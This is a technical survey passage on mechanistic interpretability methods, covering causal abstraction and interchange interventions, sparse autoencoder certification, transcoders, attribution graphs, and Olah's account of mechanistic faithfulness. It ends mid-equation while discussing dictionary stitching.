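Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one, provides a way to test claims such as that some part of a network holds a running total. A loss score cannot confirm such a claim, since it shows only whether a stand-in preserves the output. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) wrote a high-level model, a small algorithm with named variables, and aligned each variable with a part of the network. They then intervened on both the model and the network to see whether they responded alike.

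Their example is a network that adds three digits. The proposed algorithm computes $S=x+y$ and then $S+z$, and the hypothesis is that the network stores $S$ at a particular location. To test this, we run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activation at that location. We then run it on (1, 2, 3), which would normally give 6, but overwrite the location with the recorded activation. The same swap in the algorithm replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5 and gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should also output 12 if the hypothesis is right.

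The hypothesis can fail. If the location held only $x$, the network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it already held the full total, the output would be 15, and if the output did not depend on it, 6. Digits from 0 to 9 give a thousand inputs and a million ordered pairs, and the algorithm is an exact abstraction only if it gives the same output as the network for every swap. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. In practice they test a sample and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the two outputs match. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this accuracy to measure how faithfully an algorithm abstracts a model, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) also describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness.

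Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition. Let $\mathcal L$ be the low-level system, $\mathcal H$ the high-level model, $\tau$ a map from the states of one to the states of the other, and $\omega$ a map from interventions to interventions. Then

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal L_i)\big)=\mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

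must hold for every low-level intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. In one of their examples, two neurons compute ReLU($x_1-x_2$) and ReLU($x_2-x_1$). Together they stand for the yes-or-no variable "$x_1$ equals $x_2$", which is true when the two neurons have the same activation. The variable throws away how far apart the inputs are.

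Here, faithfulness at a chosen resolution means that the analyst may discard any distinction, provided that the remaining variables still influence one another as the algorithm specifies. This condition does not determine which resolution to use, because a table of inputs and outputs satisfies it, as *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) notes, and so does the complete network taken as a model of itself.

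The 2021 study also applied the method to language. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, where the sentences combine quantifiers and negations such as "not every" and "no". A classifier built on BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, was right 88% of the time, compared with 46% for an older type of network. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT classifier, unlike the older network, partly followed the tree of intermediate steps in a logical algorithm for the task.

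Aligning variables with whole neurons fails if the network spreads a variable over many of them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) therefore allows distributed interchange interventions. Multiply the activations by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which amounts to a rotation (possibly with a reflection), swap some of the new coordinates, and undo the rotation:

$$h'=R^\top\big(m\odot Rh_{\text{source}}+(1-m)\odot Rh_{\text{base}}\big)$$

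The vector $m$ has a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the rest. Distributed alignment search learns $R$ by gradient descent so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. Feucht and colleagues, who moved sums between prompts in their study of month arithmetic, describe a version that keeps only a few rotated dimensions.

### When the map does the work

The definition does not require $R$ to be a rotation; any invertible map would do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that allowing any such map makes the definition trivial. Under mild conditions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it. The conditions are that the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are; that each input produces a distinct activation at every layer; that every output is reachable from some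 activation at every layer; and that the layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The adding network shows roughly how this can happen. Each input produces a distinct activation, so a flexible map can compute $x+y$ from the activation and write it into a separate group of coordinates. Replacing that group in the run on (1, 2, 3) with its value from the run on (4, 5, 6) gives a combination of coordinates that the network never generated. The inverse map must turn this combination into some activation, which can be one from which the later layers output 12. Because the map computes the sum, the network passes the test whether or not it ever added $x$ and $y$ itself.

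The problem also appears with maps that researchers can train. Sutter and colleagues used invertible neural networks as maps on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learned the task. Yet with a nonlinear map, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, even though they contain no trained computation. On a simpler task, testing whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal, an untrained network reached over 80%.

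The nonlinear map generalised to new sentences with familiar names, but its accuracy collapsed on names that had not appeared in training, so it had learned the names and not a general rule. An ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed this. Linear maps behaved better, in that their accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model rose roughly as the model learned the task. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did, which suggests that a linear map can also learn part of the task.

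Philosophers have met this problem in older debates about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. If any mapping from physical states to computational states counts, almost anything computes almost everything. Geiger and colleagues (2025) accept that looser constraints on the map may allow too many claims about what a system represents, and they argue for tying the question to generalisation and prediction. In practice, researchers restrict the map, for example to rotations or, as in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), to linear maps that cannot magnify their input.

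Restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks store information linearly, which can be wrong. A concept that the network encodes nonlinearly will look absent. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only where there is independent reason to expect linear encoding. They admit that otherwise one must trade accuracy against the complexity of the map, with no principled way to balance the two. Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them find spurious pathways, in which features that are causally unrelated to the proposed variable together imitate it. In one case the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were safer there, but failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

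### Can two explanations both be right?

Even with the simplest maps, passing every swap does not single out one algorithm. According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that many algorithms can align with the same network. In the adding example, suppose the network's middle layer copies $x$, $y$ and $z$ into three neurons, and the output neuron adds them in one step. If $S=x+y$ is aligned with the first two neurons, every swap agrees with the algorithm. Every swap also agrees with a rival algorithm that first computes $y+z$, if that sum is aligned with the last two neurons. Both algorithms are exact abstractions of the network, although it never computes a sum of two numbers.

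The test therefore shows that the location carries enough information to determine $x+y$ and that the network uses it as the algorithm predicts, but this high-level model is too coarse to settle whether the network adds those two numbers first. A critic may consider this ambiguity fatal, but one can equally say that both algorithms are accurate at their own level of detail, and that the mistake is to read either as a full account of the steps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under matching interventions does not show where in the network each variable resides unless one also specifies which part corresponds to which variable.

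### Certifying a sparse stand-in

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* describes the training of a sparse autoencoder as itself a search for a causal abstraction of the network. Few researchers check an autoencoder that strictly, however, and most still rely on an average loss over some sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced the informal judgement with a statistical guarantee. They take a pretrained autoencoder, keep the 64 strongest latents at each position, and route the reconstruction through the model's remaining layers. From a separate calibration text they collect the pool of latents that ever come into use, and restrict the stand-in to that pool. With high probability over the test sample, the loss $R(M)$ of the original model on new text then satisfies

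$$R(M)\ \le\ \hat R_{\text{stand-in}}+\hat\varepsilon+\Delta\hat\eta+\text{sampling terms}$$

The first term is the stand-in's measured loss. $\hat\varepsilon$ is the average difference between its loss and the model's, and $\hat\eta$ is the share of test sequences that need a latent outside the pool. $\Delta$ is the largest difference in loss that a sequence can produce, and the sampling terms shrink as the sample grows. The bound is non-vacuous if it is below the loss of a predictor that assigns every token the same probability, which is 16.97 bits for Llama 3 8B.

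A stricter version, which adds a penalty to cover every possible pool of the same size, became non-vacuous after about 2,000 test sequences for GPT-2 small, 3,000 for Gemma 2B and 5,000 for Llama. The choice of layer mattered much more in Llama than in GPT-2 small. At layer 30 of Llama, the terms that do not depend on sample size total about 7.17 bits (6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049). At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 they total between 17.05 and 26.29 bits, so no amount of test data could certify those stand-ins. To find out why, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the predictions readable from the activations one or more layers after the swap. Errors introduced at early layers grew sharply within a layer or two, while those introduced at late layers stayed nearly constant.

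The framework can fail an autoencoder and show why it failed, but its threshold for passing is very low. If the stand-in predicts worse than the model, the bound counts the gap $\hat\varepsilon$ twice, because the stand-in's own loss already includes it. Even so, Llama's loss in this test is 5.29 bits, so with a perfect pool and unlimited data the stand-in's loss could be up to about 5.8 bits per token higher and still pass. That corresponds to giving the right token a probability some 57 times lower on (geometric) average. At layer 20 the stand-in passed after 450,000 sequences, yet its most likely next token matched the model's only 36% of the time. Even at layer 30 the match was only 67%. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal note that measuring the model directly gives a tighter bound on its loss, and that their certificate covers predictions, not what the latents mean. The measured gap $\hat\varepsilon$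 is probably more informative than whether an autoencoder passes.

### Splitting neurons without any error

In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) split each neuron into several subunits whose activations add up exactly to the neuron's value before its nonlinear function, which makes the decomposition faithful by construction. They collect the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, compute how much each unit in the previous layer contributed for each input (its activation times its weight), and cluster these contribution patterns. If a neuron responds to both dogs and violins, different earlier units should drive it in the two cases, so the contributions should form two clusters.

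The method then divides the neuron's incoming weights among the clusters. If an earlier unit contributes clearly more to one cluster, or to a group of clusters, than to all the others, its weight goes to that cluster or is shared equally within the group. Otherwise all $K$ subunits receive an equal share. For example, a neuron might have weights (2, 3, 1), where the first input matters for dogs, the second for violins, and the third for both. The dog subunit gets (2, 0, 0.5) and the violin subunit (0, 3, 0.5). If a picture of a dog produces activations (1, 0, 2) in the earlier units, the original neuron has the value 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, the dog subunit 3 and the violin subunit 1. The subunits' values add up to the original neuron's value for every input, because their weights add up to the original weights.

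Dividing the weights at random would also satisfy this guarantee, so perfect faithfulness is not evidence that the clusters are good. That depends on whether the subunits are more coherent than the neurons. On the image model DINOv2, Bağcı and colleagues measured the similarity of the images that most strongly activate each unit. Raw neurons scored 36.2, the best sparse autoencoder 56.9 and DUNE 64.9. With three vision-language models as judges, DUNE ranked second of twelve, behind an older matrix factorisation method that reconstructs the activations poorly. On a test of how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation across all images, DUNE scored 34.1 and the best autoencoder 33.0, a difference about the size of the variation between runs.

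The comparison also illustrates a tradeoff in sparse autoencoders between preserving accuracy and having coherent latents. Replacing DINOv2's activations with an ordinary autoencoder's reconstructions reduced classification accuracy from 84.3% to 77.6%. One newer design kept accuracy at 84.27%, but its latents were less coherent than the raw neurons. DUNE lost no accuracy, and it did better than four autoencoders at removing one object from a model's image captions while keeping the others.

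The method gives up sparsity. The violin subunit in the example still has a value of 1 on the picture of a dog, and real subunits are active on most inputs and sometimes negative, so a reader cannot explain an activation by listing a few of them. So far the method covers linear layers and the simplest convolutions, but not attention, which moves information between positions in a language model. Because the method treats each neuron separately, subunits of different neurons can stand for the same concept. Pruning the duplicates would make the dictionary smaller, but the sum would no longer be exact.

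## 2024 to 2025: sparse graphs built from replacement layers

A decomposition can preserve a network's outputs without showing how its units affect one another. Suppose 30 latents are active before a layer and 30 after it. If every later latent depends on every earlier one, a reader has 900 dependencies to follow for a single token at that layer, even if all 60 latents have clear meanings. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compare this to reading code, where a function with 5 arguments is manageable and one with 32,000 is nearly impossible to reason about. In 2024 researchers began to look for few connections between latents as well as few active latents. They represented the network as a computational graph, with latents as nodes and their effects on one another as edges, and searched it for the circuit, the small part that carries out a given behaviour.

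### Circuits made of autoencoder latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built such graphs for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. They trained sparse autoencoders at three places in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream. Each activation is the autoencoder's reconstruction plus an error, and the errors made up 1 to 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues kept these errors in the graph as separate nodes, so the graph computes exactly what the model computes.

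To find the nodes that matter, they compared pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", using a metric $m$, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's indirect effect is the change in $m$ on the first prompt when the node takes the value $a_{\text{patch}}$ that it has on the second:

$$\mathrm{IE}=m\big(x_{\text{clean}}\mid a=a_{\text{patch}}\big)-m(x_{\text{clean}})\approx\nabla_a m\cdot(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}})$$

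Measuring this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every node. The approximation on the right needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all nodes together. It underestimated the effects of some nodes in the earliest layers, so the main experiments used gradients from ten points between the two values. Similarly, the score of an edge from node $u$ to node $d$ is how far the swap in $u$ moves $d$, multiplied by how strongly $d$ affects $m$. They then dropped every node and edge whose score fell below a threshold.

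To test a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average value and computed

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with all nodes set to their averages. On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. The comparison favours the latents, because one error node is a whole vector and can carry far more than one neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes of the residual stream, performance suffered badly. They also measured completeness, by which they meant how well the model still performs without the circuit. Ablating a few nodes was enough to eliminate its performance, compared with hundreds of neurons.

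Circuits that a person can read in full may explain much less of a model's behavior. Marks and colleagues annotated by hand an 86-node circuit for subject-verb agreement in sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the relative clause, where the model needs that information again. The account is plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

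### Connections that hold on every prompt

The edges in these circuits describe particular prompts, because an autoencoder latent before an MLP affects one after it through the MLP's neurons, and which neurons are on depends on the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* illustrates this with surnames. If a latent for Polish surnames drives a later latent on one prompt, that does not show whether English surnames would also drive it, or whether Polish surnames always do.

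A transcoder removes the obstacle because its latents stand in for the neurons. Let $d_i$ be the direction that latent $i$ writes and $e_j$ the direction that a latent $j$ in a later layer reads. At the same position in the text, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

$$z_i(x)\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

Only the strength $z_i$ depends on the prompt. For example, if $d_i=(1,2)$ and $e_j=(0.5,-0.1)$, the connection is 0.3 on every prompt, so the earlier latent adds 1.2 to the later one's input at strength 4 and 3 at strength 10. To build a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues started from one latent, kept its largest contributors, did the same for each of those, and joined the resulting paths. They took the attention pattern as given where information moves between positions.

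Their most convincing test was blind. They picked random latents from a GPT-2 small transcoder and tried to work out what each responded to without reading the text that activates it. For one latent in layer 8, the connections pointed to a semicolon at the current position, preceded by an opening parenthesis, a surname and a year. They guessed that it fires on semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the activating text confirmed this. Because the guess could easily have been wrong, it is better evidence than a label written after reading the examples.

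They also revisited prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", on which GPT-2 small must predict a later year. Replacing the MLP in layer 10 with a handful of transcoder latents recovered most of the model's performance, while doing the same with neurons took many more of them. But performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th latent, which raised all years equally, and even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP.

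### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied the approach to all the MLPs of an 18-layer research model and of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents each read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its prediction for the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

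$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the latents that read at layer $\ell'$. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest dictionary for the research model had 10 million latents, of which 88 were active per token on average, and left a normalised error of about 11.5%. For Haiku the figures were 30 million, 235 and 21.7%.

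Letting each latent write to many layers shortens the graphs. Models often strengthen the same information layer after layer, which separate transcoders show as a chain of near-identical latents. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer version represented all of it with latents in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it hides any real chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthen one another.

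Replacing every MLP in the research model with the cross-layer transcoder produces a replacement model. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still gives a figure of about 50% for complete replacement.

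For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues built a local replacement model. They added back the transcoder's error at each layer and position, and fixed the attention patterns and normalisation factors (the numbers by which the network rescales its activations) at their original values. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, but this is not evidence that the latents are accurate, because the same correction would make any transcoder match, even one whose latents never fired. The construction makes each latent's input, before its threshold is applied, a linear sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

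An attribution graph records those contributions. Its nodes are the embeddings of the input tokens (the vectors with which the model represents them at the start), the active latents, the errors, and the candidate output tokens. The edge from $s$ to $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear paths between them through the residual stream and the fixed attention. An error node has outgoing edges only. It marks an influence whose origin the graph cannot trace.

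In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one set of paths computes the approximate size of the sum and another computes its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself. The same pattern would give 92 when the latents for a second number ending in 9 are suppressed, but the model answered 91. These results support the division into two pathways better than they support any exact account of how the model computes the last digit.

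### Pruning and scoring the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers keep only the part with the most influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, which gives a matrix $A$. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the total influence over paths of every length is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

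By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes that together carry 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that carry 98% of the influence in the pruned graph. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the same thresholds after limiting the graph to the 7,500 most influential latents.

Graphs of long texts need more drastic simplification. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), each node represents a latent's activity over a whole conversation turn. For one 14-turn conversation, pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. That was still too many to read, and the final subgraph was assembled by hand from the strongest edges.

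Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of explained influence. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come from errors, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. (It is unrelated to the completeness that Marks and colleagues measured.) The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that one can trace all the way back to the input tokens. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error, and the latent gets half of its input from a token and half from another error. The completeness score is

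$$\frac{1\times0.8+0.8\times0.5}{1+0.8}\approx0.67$$

and the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The replacement score is stricter because errors compound along a path.

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the cross-layer transcoder's graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37, so the cross-layer design mostly helped to trace whole paths. Pruning lowers completeness, because the nodes it removes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for a prompt about a made-up acronym:

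| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in their case studies are even smaller, because the researchers grouped similar latents by hand and left out parts they considered necessary but uninteresting. They chose not to score the result. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping and applies both scores to the simplified graph, counting only grouped latents as explained.

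Neither score measures whether the original model uses the connections in the graph. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effect on later latents with the influence in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. They note that part of this agreement is nearly automatic because, with attention fixed, a direct edge is a linear effect that the intervention almost has to reproduce. The real test is therefore of effects two or more steps away. They also applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the two changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer.

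The method fails on some prompts. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the predicted word "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but it cannot show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. When a request for malware used scrambled capitals and spelling, almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node. The graphs also omit inactive latents, even when the answer depends on a latent being kept off.

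Moving from single prompts to the whole model is also hard. The weights between a transcoder's latents don't depend on the prompt, but many of them are interference because millions of latents share one residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues found that a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected latents that were never active together in their sample of about 150 million tokens. When they kept only the latents active on two-digit addition, most connections made sense.

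### Penalising the connections themselves

None of these training objectives asks for few connections. Farnik and colleagues added that demand. They trained one autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output, and kept the real MLP between them. The Jacobian $J$ of this combination is a matrix whose entry $J_{ij}$ gives how fast output latent $i$ changes with input latent $j$. The training objective is

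$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the MLP's input and output, $k$ is the number of latents that each autoencoder keeps active, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

A small linear layer illustrates the effect of the penalty. Suppose it maps $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_1+x_2,\ x_1-x_2)$. If the output latents are the two output entries, each depends on both inputs, and the absolute values in the Jacobian add up to 4. If the output latents instead point along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, they equal $\sqrt2\,x_1$ and $\sqrt2\,x_2$, so each depends on a single input and the sum falls to 2.83. Both choices reconstruct the output perfectly, so reconstruction error alone would not favor the second, more readable one.

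With 32,000 latents on each side, the full Jacobian would have about a billion entries per token. Inactive input latents cannot contribute, and only active output latents matter, so with $k=32$ active latents on each side, 1,024 entries remain. Training a pair with the penalty took 72 minutes on the smallest model, slightly longer than training two ordinary autoencoders at 33 minutes each.

On Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, a moderate penalty made the Jacobian far sparser, while reconstruction worsened only slightly and automated labelling scores stayed about the same. A Jacobian describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested a larger change by subtracting 1 from input latents, whose median strength was about 2.5. For 97.7% of pairs of input and output latents, the Jacobian nearly exactly predicted the change in the output latent. Jacobians were much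 less sparse in networks with randomly reset weights, which suggests that the method finds structure learned in training.

The result covers one MLP at a time, and the MLP is of an older type than most recent models use. Farnik and colleagues inspected the strongest pairs of latents and found them generally interpretable, but they left a proper interpretation of the connections for later work.

### The right output by the wrong mechanism

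Farnik and colleagues left the original MLP in place, whereas a transcoder replaces it. This raises the problem of mechanistic faithfulness, described by Olah (2025) in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, which is whether the replacement reaches its outputs by the same mechanism as the original. An autoencoder's latents describe what an activation contains, and a clumsy description can still be true. A transcoder's latents are used to explain how a layer works, and that explanation can be false even if every latent has a clear meaning and the output is right on all the training data. The false mechanism may then fail on unusual inputs, where a researcher most needs a reliable explanation.

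Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each entry of its input. Two ReLU neurons per entry do this exactly:

$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each entry of the input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer finds nearly these same units. Olah then made one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, recur in the training data. With $p$ making up 5% of the data, the transcoder also learned a unit of the form

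$$y \mathrel{+}= p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

This unit detects $p$ and outputs $p$. The ordinary units for the first three entries shifted so that they no longer fired on $p$.

With λ = 1 and $b=2$, the dot product on $p$ is 3, so the unit's strength is 1 and the output is exactly right. The layer needs three active neurons for this input, but the transcoder needs only one unit, so its sparsity penalty is smaller. If the first entry of $p$ drops to 0.9, the layer's output becomes (0.9, 1, 1, 0, …). The memorising unit's strength falls to 0.9 and, if the other units stay inactive, the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, …). The transcoder's second and third outputs therefore depend on the first input, although the layer has no such connection.

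A transcoder can memorise an input that the layer treats like any other only if the input recurs in the transcoder's training data and training rewards sparsity. Olah varied how often the input recurred and how strongly training rewarded sparsity, and the product of the two determined whether memorising units appeared. Neither condition is unusual, since real training text contains repeated passages and every transcoder described so far rewards sparsity.

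A transcoder can diverge only so far from the original model's computation, because it has to predict the layer's output after a single nonlinear step. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every operation, which would probably force them to be the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this constraint somewhat, since one latent can cover several of the model's layers.

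### Matching the Jacobian

The two mechanisms agree on $p$ itself but respond differently to small changes, so their Jacobians differ. Among the first three entries, the layer's Jacobian at $p$ is the identity matrix, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising unit's Jacobian is a matrix of ones:

$$J_{\text{MLP}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

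Olah therefore proposed adding the squared difference to the training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2=K\,\mathbb{E}_v\big[\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}v-J_{\text{transcoder}}v\rVert_2^2\big]$$

The left side adds up the squared differences between entries, here 6. Computing it directly for a real layer would take a huge amount of computation. The right side averages over random directions $v$ and needs only the effect of each Jacobian on $v$, which takes little computation. The constant $K$ depends on the distribution of $v$, and is 1 if the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. In the toy problem, this penalty removed the memorising unit, but the units for the three affected entries remained slightly rotated.

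The Jacobian is a natural target because different weights can compute the same function. Reordering a ReLU layer's neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, does not change the layer's output. The Jacobian also stays the same under these changes, but it still shows which connections are in use on each input. However, two mechanisms that compute the same function everywhere have the same Jacobian. For example, the absolute value equals both $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which takes two neurons, and $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-x$, which takes one neuron and a linear term. Both have the same slope at every point except zero. A Jacobian mismatch can therefore show that a transcoder is unfaithful, but a perfect match does not prove that it is faithful.

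Olah did not want a perfect match either. If the original layer stores features in superposition, a feature may be spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When that feature is active, one would expect the layer's Jacobian to have one large component for the feature and nine small ones from the neurons' other uses. A transcoder that reproduced the small components would be copying an artefact of how the layer stores features. Nobody has specified how much mismatch to allow, so the size of the mismatch cannot clearly show whether a transcoder passes.

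A transcoder could also get around the sparsity penalty with units that have large weights and very negative biases. Such a unit is barely active, so it adds little to the penalty, but its large weights can still adjust the Jacobian. Olah suggested also penalizing each unit's contribution to the Jacobian if this became a problem.

### Which failure is worse

Olah sorts the complaints about sparse autoencoders and transcoders into those about mechanistic faithfulness and those about simplicity. Simplicity here means that the decomposition describes the mechanisms in the cleanest way. Tiling a manifold with many latents is a failure of simplicity.

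Olah considers faithfulness more important than simplicity. Researchers can learn true things about the model from a faithful transcoder, though a lack of simplicity makes this harder. Without faithfulness, a clear explanation may be wrong, and its clarity makes the error harder to notice. This ranking is persuasive, but the two concerns are harder to separate in practice than in principle. A faithful graph with a million edges teaches a reader little, and the pressure to simplify produced the memorising unit. Olah also thinks that many complaints involve both concerns and that faithfulness is probably a matter of degree.

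He describes the note as very preliminary. It shows that a transcoder can learn a false mechanism in a problem with one nonlinear layer and a deliberately repeated input, but it does not measure how often this happens in language models.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many latents that read and write in nearly the same directions as a single neuron. In late layers, these accounted for around half of all latent activity. Only these latents matched the MLP's Jacobian well and recurred reliably across training runs with different random seeds. The weights of the other latents stayed closer to their random starting values.

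Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried replacing the transcoder with the 50 or so most active neurons at each position, plus a linear map trained to correct the MLP's output. This replacement preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures, and Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced that result when they left out the linear map. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour.

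This fits Olah's worry, but it doesn't show that the other latents are false. They capture some narrow concepts that neurons miss. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching latent's strongest example contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while for neurons it almost never did. If a mechanism is spread over many neurons, a poor match with the Jacobian is harder to interpret, for the reason Olah gave. Some transcoders also had higher replacement scores than neurons in attribution graphs at the sparsity levels researchers use.

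A more direct check needs a network whose mechanism researchers know in advance. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model in which each MLP's output is, by construction, a sum of a few vectors, one for each active neuron. A transcoder's directions were 52.6% closer to these vectors, by average cosine similarity, than those of an autoencoder trained on the MLP's output. This supports the switch from describing activations to imitating the layer. But the experiment did not compare transcoders with the raw neurons, which are the correct answer in this model by design. Two later approaches avoid the replacement layer. One trains networks with few nonzero weights from the start, and the other splits an existing network's weights. Researchers have since compared the second approach with transcoders.

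## Late 2024 to early 2025: no dictionary size gives a final list of units

A circuit made of latents takes its nodes from a dictionary, and researchers choose that dictionary's size before training it. The choice would matter little if larger dictionaries settled on one list of units, as Bricken and colleagues had conjectured. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the conjecture in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is complete, atomic (indivisible) and unique. Unique means that only one such set exists, so two researchers who decompose the same layer should arrive at the same list.

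Earlier results conflicted on what a larger dictionary changes. Bricken and colleagues had seen one base64 latent split into three in a larger dictionary, which suggests that size changes only the level of detail. But a later, larger autoencoder from Anthropic had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent, which suggests that small dictionaries miss some concepts entirely.

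### Stitching two dictionaries together

To separate finer copies from new information, Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8, doubling the size each time from 768 latents to 98,304. An autoencoder's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so one can move a latent between dictionaries by moving its term. If $A$ is the set of latents kept from the smaller dictionary and $B$ the set taken from the larger, the stitched reconstruction is

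$$\hat x=b+\sum_{i\in A}f_i d_i+\sum_{j\in B}f_j d_j$$

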